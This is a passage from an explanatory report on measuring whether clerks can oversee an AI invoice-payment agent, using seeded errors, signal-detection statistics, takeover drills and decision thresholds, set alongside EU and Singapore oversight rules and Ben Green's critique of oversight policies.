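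4. Stop the error from spreading. An agent could save the false account number in the supplier's record and then send genuine payments to it. The company should restore the records and the agent's memory the same day.
5. Reveal the seed before anyone calls the supplier about a fraud that never happened. The clerk's decision to call counts as a catch.
6. Compare the seeds with the day's payments every evening, and suspend the programme if one has reached the bank.

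Blocks of the first kind already exist for ordinary payments. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes a payroll agent at the company Terminal 3. Before each payroll run, the human resources director caps the total transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the director's limits and blocks anything outside them.

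### What 60 seeds can show

Suppose the company adds three seeds a day to the flagged list for 20 working days, and the clerks catch 45 of the 60. The catch rate is 75%, with a 95% interval of about 63% to 84%. Reading the seeds takes three hours and costs $120. Preparing them adds $800 if each takes 20 minutes.

The interval is wide enough to make the estimated loss uncertain. Suppose the clerks also stopped 75 real errors during those 20 days. If they catch real errors as often as seeds, the flagged list contained about 100 real errors, and 25 got through at a cost of $12,500. At the ends of the interval, 14 or 44 errors got through, so the loss could be from $7,000 to $22,000.

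The company could instead wait for real errors, but it would have to find the ones its clerks missed. On the flagged list, where one invoice in eight is wrong, it would need to recheck about 480 invoices to find 60 errors. That takes 24 hours and costs $960, about as much as the seeds. Across all invoices, where one in 50 is wrong, it would need to recheck 3,000, at a cost of $6,000. If the agent improved to one error a day, it would need to recheck 24,000, at a cost of $48,000. For a type of fraud that turns up twice a year, collecting 60 cases would take 30 years. The people rechecking would also miss some errors.

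### Separating skill from caution

A catch rate means little without the false-alarm rate, the share of correct invoices that the clerk blocks, because a clerk who blocks every payment catches every error. Signal detection theory combines the two rates. It assumes that each invoice looks suspicious to the clerk to some degree, and that the clerk blocks every invoice above some cut-off. Wrong invoices look more suspicious on average, but some correct ones look more suspicious than some wrong ones. A more cautious clerk uses a lower cut-off, and so catches more errors but also blocks more correct payments.

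Sensitivity, written d′, measures how far apart the two groups are, in standard deviations:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. If the clerks catch 75% of errors and block 5% of correct invoices, d′ is 0.674 − (−1.645), or about 2.32. If they became more cautious and blocked 20% of correct invoices with the same d′, z(catch rate) would be 2.32 − 0.84 = 1.48, so they would catch about 93% of errors.

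That forecast is probably too hopeful. In *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019) asked 31 professional screeners to call for a search more readily. Their measured d′ fell, although it should have stayed the same. A likely reason is that threats vary more than harmless bags do, so some remain hard to recognise however cautious the screener is. A second experiment used 122 screeners' confidence ratings to estimate that, as the cut-off moves, z(catch rate) changes only about half as much as z(false-alarm rate).

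With a ratio of 0.5 to 0.6, as in several baggage studies, the clerks' catch rate would rise to 86% or 88%, not 93%. Sterchi and colleagues advise researchers who don't know the true ratio to do the calculation with both 0.5 and 1.

Whether the extra caution pays depends on how many correct invoices are on the list:

| List | Extra errors caught a day | Extra correct payments blocked a day | Daily result |
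|---|---|---|---|
| 40 flagged invoices | 0.5 to 0.9 | 5 | Saves about $140 to $320 |
| All 400 invoices | 0.9 to 1.4 | 59 | Loses about $750 to $1,030 |

A manager could reasonably tell clerks to block more invoices if they read only the flagged ones, but that instruction would waste money if they read every invoice.

The company also needs enough correct invoices in the test. Gan and Gan calculate that 100 wrong and 100 correct cases give d′ a standard error of about 0.25 in their example, and that raising the number of correct cases to 400 cuts it to 0.16. When false alarms are rare, most of the uncertainty comes from the correct cases. Live work already supplies these. Over 20 days the flagged list contains about 700 correct invoices, which together with the 60 seeds puts d′ between about 1.9 and 2.7.

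### How seeded tests mislead

Clerks may learn to recognise the seeds, for example because the planted invoices all arrive at 10 a.m., or because the same person writes them and always uses round amounts. Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that screeners could search for the signs of a projected image and neglect real threats. The company can check for this by occasionally asking clerks which of the errors they caught were planted. If they can tell, the catch rate on seeds is poor evidence of how well they catch real errors.

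Seeds can also be too easy, because people plant the errors they can think of. In the second experiment by Sterchi and colleagues, half the bags held a prohibited item, and none of the items came from the airport's training system. The screeners caught 70% of them, well below the 88% for projected threats in live work, although the images also differed in other ways. The invoice company can compare its seeds with the blind recheck of accepted and blocked invoices described earlier. One week of rechecking gave a catch rate of 64% for real errors, which is within the interval for the seeds. If the recheck still gives 64% after several months while the seeds give 75%, the company should make the seeds harder and use the lower figure until it has done so.

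Planting three wrong invoices a day raises the share of wrong invoices on the flagged list from 12.5% to 18.6%. People find more errors when errors are common, so frequent planting changes the catch rate it is meant to measure. The test may be keeping clerks more alert than they will be once it ends. To find out, the company could plant five a day in some weeks and one a day in others. If the catch rate is higher in the weeks with five, the figure from the other weeks is closer to normal performance. Some companies may prefer to keep planting errors permanently to keep clerks alert. That is a sensible use of $6 a day in reading time, but the evidence that planted errors improve attention is mixed, so they should not rely on it.

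The colleague who rechecks decisions in an audit may miss errors too. Including a few planted errors in the audit sample gives an estimate of how many. Audits are still necessary, because only a recheck of real decisions can reveal a kind of error that nobody thought to plant. For overrides, the auditor should also check what happened next, because a clerk may have correctly blocked a payment but left the agent using the rule that caused it.

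### Switching the agent off

A takeover drill tests whether people can do the work when the agent stops. In a half-day drill, 200 invoices arrive and one clerk can process about 80, so the clerk has to decide which ones can wait. The company should record how long the clerk takes to work out which of the morning's payments the agent had finished, whether the urgent payments go out on time, and how many deliberately planted errors the clerk catches without help.

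The first drill should be announced and held in a quiet week, with someone ready to restart the agent. Later drills should be less convenient. Gan and Gan recommend testing the whole period until help arrives and warn against relying on a demonstration in which every resource is available. If the company expects a repair to take three days, one successful morning with its best clerk doesn't show that it could manage for that long. The drill should also use the kind of invoices people would face in a real failure. If the agent fails because suppliers have adopted a new invoice format, people will have to process invoices in that unfamiliar format.

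An agent or checker can also fail while it keeps running. In a test copy of the system, the company could turn off the flag for changed bank accounts without telling the clerks, then see how long it takes anyone to notice. It can look for the same problem in live work by regularly scoring the flagging software on newly planted errors. A falling score can show, before anyone reports a fault, that the software is missing more of the current errors.

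Testing people and software separately also shows how well they work together. In Gan and Gan's model, the squares of their sensitivities add up. The figures below are invented, and all assume 5% false alarms:

| Tested on comparable cases | Catch rate | d′ | d′² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk without the software | 56% | 1.80 | 3.24 |
| Software alone | 64% | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| Both together, as predicted | 85% | 2.69 | 7.24 |
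| Both together, as measured | 75% | 2.32 | 5.38 |

The missing ten percentage points could mean that the clerk defers to the software, or that both rely on the same clues. Part of the gap may also come from the software's yes-or-no flag, which gives the clerk less information than a graded score would. With 100 wrong and 100 correct cases, d′² has a standard error of about 0.8 in Gan and Gan's example, so a gap of this size could be due to chance. The company would need several hundred cases before redesigning anything in response to the gap.

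### What the law asks for

The EU's AI Act has two main provisions on human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes staying aware of automation bias and overriding or stopping the system. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Gan and Gan observe that the Act does not specify how people keep that competence when AI does the routine work, or how anyone verifies that they are competent to work while an automated component is unavailable.

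These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. For most systems already in use by then, the duties will apply only if the design changes significantly. The regulation also weakened a separate duty on training. Companies previously had to ensure their staff's AI literacy, but now they must take measures to support it.

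Official guidance is incomplete. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding and cover which systems count as high-risk. The Commission said that guidelines on the requirements for those systems and on deployers' duties would come later. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that, under the draft, adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk class, because it doesn't change the system's purpose.

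An agent that only pays suppliers does not resemble the high-risk examples on the European Commission's *AI Act* page, which include sorting job applications and scoring credit. The same agent would resemble one of them if a company let it screen job applicants. Another law firm, Hogan Lovells, warns that the draft could also bring general-purpose agents under the high-risk rules if their documentation doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses.

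Singapore's framework is a best-practice guide, first published in January 2026, according to CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*. It covers agents directly and is more specific about how to check that human oversight works. IMDA recommends human approval before irreversible actions, including payments, and regular audits of whether the oversight remains effective. Its suggested warning signs are a low override rate, short response times, and reviewers whose decisions differ markedly from those of other reviewers.

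These figures are easy to collect and can show where to look, but none of them is a catch rate. A clerk who catches twice as many errors as anyone else would also stand out as unusual. A company could follow IMDA's advice and add seeds to find out whether a clerk's unusual figures reflect good or poor checking. A drill can test another of IMDA's recommendations, that the system should refuse an action by default when the human supervisor can't be reached. The company can make the clerk unavailable for an hour and see whether any payments go out.

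### Whether oversight rules do harm

The policy scholar Ben Green argues that rules requiring human oversight of algorithms can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green surveyed 41 policies and compared them with research on how people use algorithmic advice. The policies relied on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes, but the research suggested that people mostly can't. Green concluded that such policies give false reassurance. They allow governments to adopt flawed algorithms because a person is nominally in charge, and they shift blame for errors from the agencies and vendors who chose the system to the front-line worker who used it.

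The invoice company could easily do the same. It could tell its auditors that a clerk approves every payment, then discipline the clerk when a fraud gets through, without anyone asking whether the agent should have been resolving mismatches at all.

Researchers who think oversight can work reply that Green's evidence counts against badly designed oversight. Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out four conditions for a person to oversee a system effectively: enough power to change what the system does, access to the relevant information, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Someone who approves 400 payments from a screen that hides the delivery note fails the second condition, however hard they try. Gan and Gan go further and give organisations a way to measure whether people can check the work.

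The replies show that failure is not inevitable, but they don't answer much of Green's criticism. A list of conditions is as easy to put in a policy document as a requirement for human approval. Green proposed that before agencies adopt an algorithm, they should have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that people can oversee it. A test programme can supply that evidence, but it can't settle whether using the algorithm is justified, because a recruitment agent may be unsuitable for reasons unrelated to its reviewers' catch rate.

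### Deciding in advance what a bad result triggers

Testing gives the same false reassurance if the company does nothing about a bad result, so it should set its thresholds for action before it sees any results. One threshold is a catch rate of about 68%. Below that, holding every flagged invoice for investigation is cheaper than having clerks read them.

The measured rate of 75% is above the 68% threshold, but its interval starts at 63%, so 60 seeds can't rule out a true rate below the threshold. If the clerks kept catching 75%, ruling that out would take about 180 seeds. Until then, the company can carry on as it is but should not give the agent more to do. The company can reasonably demand less evidence for pulling back than for expanding, because a needless pause does little harm and can be reversed.

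| Test result | Response |
|---|---|
| Clerks catch less than 68% of seeds on the flagged list | Smaller hand-over: hold every flagged invoice for investigation until the cause is clear |
| They do well in an announced test but badly in daily work | Redesign: shorter sessions, fewer notifications, or a decision before they see the agent's answer |
| They do badly in both | More training, then a new test before they approve payments alone |
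| They miss more than half of one kind of error, over at least 20 seeds | Smaller hand-over: people handle that kind of invoice again |
| The software flags less than 76% of the errors planted at arrival | Redesign: flag more invoices, or return to full review |
| Urgent payments go out late in a drill, or clerks catch less than half the seeds | Smaller hand-over until the company passes a repeat drill |

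The invoice company's software already fails one of these tests, because it flags only 5 in 8 errors (63%), below the 76% threshold. But that threshold assumes that clerks would still catch 75% of errors if they read all 400 invoices, so the company should measure that rate before it returns to full review.

Thresholds for individual clerks need more care. If a clerk catches 15 of 20 seeds, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate runs from 53% to 89%, so two equally good clerks can easily get very different scores. The company can offer extra practice based on 20 seeds, but it should collect far more before it takes anyone off the job. It should also keep these results out of pay and bonuses, because rewarding clerks for finding seeds gives them a reason to look for seeds.
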